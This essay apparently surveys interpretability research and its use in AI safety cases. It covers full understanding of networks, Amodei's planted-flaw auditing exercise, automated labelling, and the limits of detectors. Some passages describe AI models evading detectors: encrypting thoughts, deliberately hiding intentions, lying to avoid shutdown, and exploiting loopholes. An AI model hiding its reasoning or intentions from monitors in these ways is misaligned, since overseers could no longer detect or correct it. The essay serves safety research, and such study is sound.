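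The comparison is too favorable to the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because GPT-2 Small is an ordinary model and, even in his team's sparse models, randomly chosen parts are much harder to interpret than the published circuits. He next aims to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. Researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

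### Three meanings of full understanding

A commenter on Gao's essay asked what "full understanding" would let anyone do, and considered three answers.

The most demanding standard requires that at least one person be able to answer any question about the model without handing the work to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, an AI inherits much of that detail, and no person can keep all of it in mind.

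A weaker version requires only that a person could answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time to look up the details. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which again requires explaining the whole model.

The weakest version requires only answers that are probably right and more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter was once more hopeful about this, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. The commenter also asks why ambitious researchers who settle for probable answers should call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

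The argument against the middle version depends on which question researchers are asking. "Why did the model answer 'Austin' here?" is about a single run, and researchers could in principle account for every contribution to that answer. "Would the model ever lie to avoid being shut down?" is about every possible input, so something hidden anywhere in the model could make the researchers' conclusion wrong. Many questions that matter for safety are of the second kind.

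The last point seems only partly right. Two researchers may both accept probable answers, but one goes on to study the unexplained part of the model, while the other leaves it alone once the task is done. The commenter did not want the ambitious research to stop, and thought much of it was more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems.

Another reader argued for continuing to shrink the unexplained part. If developers use a detector to decide which version of a model to keep, they favour versions that the detector misses, whether or not those versions are safer. Someone who understood the cause of a problem could correct the cause. A third reader added that a sufficiently capable AI might encrypt its thoughts so that a detector couldn't read them.

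A mathematician raised the possibility that researchers could cover all the relevant inputs with small regions, each with its own correct explanation, and still find no explanation that holds everywhere. This would be Burnston's contextualism without the factor that explains how the parts are rearranged. Each local explanation could be useful, but nobody could be confident about a new input without knowing which region, if any, it belonged to.

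### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) makes the most optimistic forecast. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei worried that AI might advance too quickly for this to help, since systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

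As evidence of practical value, he described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

His forecast conflicts less with the complex-systems objection than it seems to. A hospital scanner can reveal a tumour without explaining how the body works, and an AI scanner could likewise find many problems in a model that remained mostly unexplained. It would be hard to confirm, though, that the scanner finds most of them. Exercises with planted flaws are valuable because the organisers know the right answer, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops in training.

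### Handing the work to AI systems

The number of parts is the easiest obstacle for automation to remove. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he believes that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. Labeling 30 million features at ten seconds each would take a person nine and a half years without a break, and labeling a billion would take over 300 years. AI systems already write these labels, and in the Goodfire studies they also designed experiments on individual neurons.

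A computer could check a billion labels, even though nobody could hold them all in mind. It could simulate the activations from all the labels at once and measure how much worse the model becomes. If the model still worked well, people would have good reason to trust the explanation without reading it, much as they can trust a computer-checked proof that is too long to read. They might use the explanation to look up one mechanism at a time.

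This approach would spare people from having to understand the whole model, but they would still have to understand the test and what it could miss. They would also have to trust the AI systems that wrote the explanation, and those systems might have the same faults as the model under study. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez and colleagues, therefore discusses guardrails for automated research and ways to combine it with human analysis.

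*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* considers the objection that people have no reason to build a theory because AI will understand itself before they do. It replies that people will need to oversee AI unless they trust it to police itself, and that a theory they can read would help. It also predicts that human experts will remain involved in breakthroughs. That prediction is less secure because it depends on how quickly AI systems improve at research.

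People may also be able to learn things from networks that they cannot at first put into words. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an account of how Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero. She drew on the idea from education of a "zone of proximal development", the range of things that learners can master with help but not yet alone. The grandmasters solved puzzles based on board positions, without any verbal explanation of the concepts. Their performance improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to tell how completely.

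The experiment is encouraging because networks might rely on concepts no one could translate into human terms, and it shows that at least some unfamiliar concepts can be taught. But the pupils were among the best chess players in the world, and learning to use a concept is different from knowing how the network computes it. The experiment also does not show how much of AlphaZero's skill depends on ideas that no person could learn.

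Teaching may be harder in subjects other than chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists need to explain their methods to colleagues, whereas a chess player only has to find good moves. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science". He thinks tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. That would work only if the solutions can be divided, and whether neural networks can be divided is still in dispute.

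### Showing that nothing is hidden

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Partial explanations can contribute a good deal to a safety case when the claim is that a mechanism exists. If researchers find a direction that represents being tested, and subtracting it changes what the model does, they have shown, without needing to understand the rest of the network, that the model has this representation and that it affects behaviour.

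Claims that a mechanism is absent are much harder to support. "This model has no hidden tendency to deceive" covers every part of the network and every input it might receive, so explaining 95 per cent of the network leaves 5 per cent where the tendency could be. A partial explanation can therefore overturn a safety case more easily than it can complete one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, finding a single direction was enough to discredit a misalignment rate of 0 per cent, but it did not rule out other hidden influences.

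A scan that finds no flaw is still evidence that a model is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many flaws the scan would miss. Suppose that one model in ten has a certain dangerous flaw, and that a scan detects the flaw in 90 per cent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw and the scan misses 10 of them. That leaves 910 models that pass, 10 of them flawed, so the risk for a model that passes falls from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If the 90 per cent rate was measured on deliberately planted flaws, and the scan detects only 30 per cent of naturally occurring ones, the risk after a clean scan falls only to 7.2 per cent.

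Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists such independent evidence among the things interpretability can supply. Two detectors that each miss 20 per cent of cases would together miss only 4 per cent if their failures were unrelated. But a model that deliberately hid its intentions might evade both.

Testing the model on many inputs cannot make up for a partial explanation either. If a million randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, the failure rate on such inputs is probably below about three in a million. But a model that misbehaved only when its input contained one particular string of ten random letters would almost certainly pass, because there are about 140 trillion such strings.

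A safety case that relies on looking inside the model therefore has to account for the remainder, the part of the computation that the explanation leaves out, though not in detail. Developers could show that the remainder is too weak to change any decision that matters, or they could monitor it while the model runs and hand control to a person whenever its influence becomes unusually large. The first option requires a limit on the worst-case combined effect of many small contributions. Even in the tiny networks that Gross and colleagues studied, allowing for the worst case made some guarantees worthless. Monitoring avoids that calculation, but it works only if the dangerous cases can be distinguished from the many harmless ones in which the remainder also matters.
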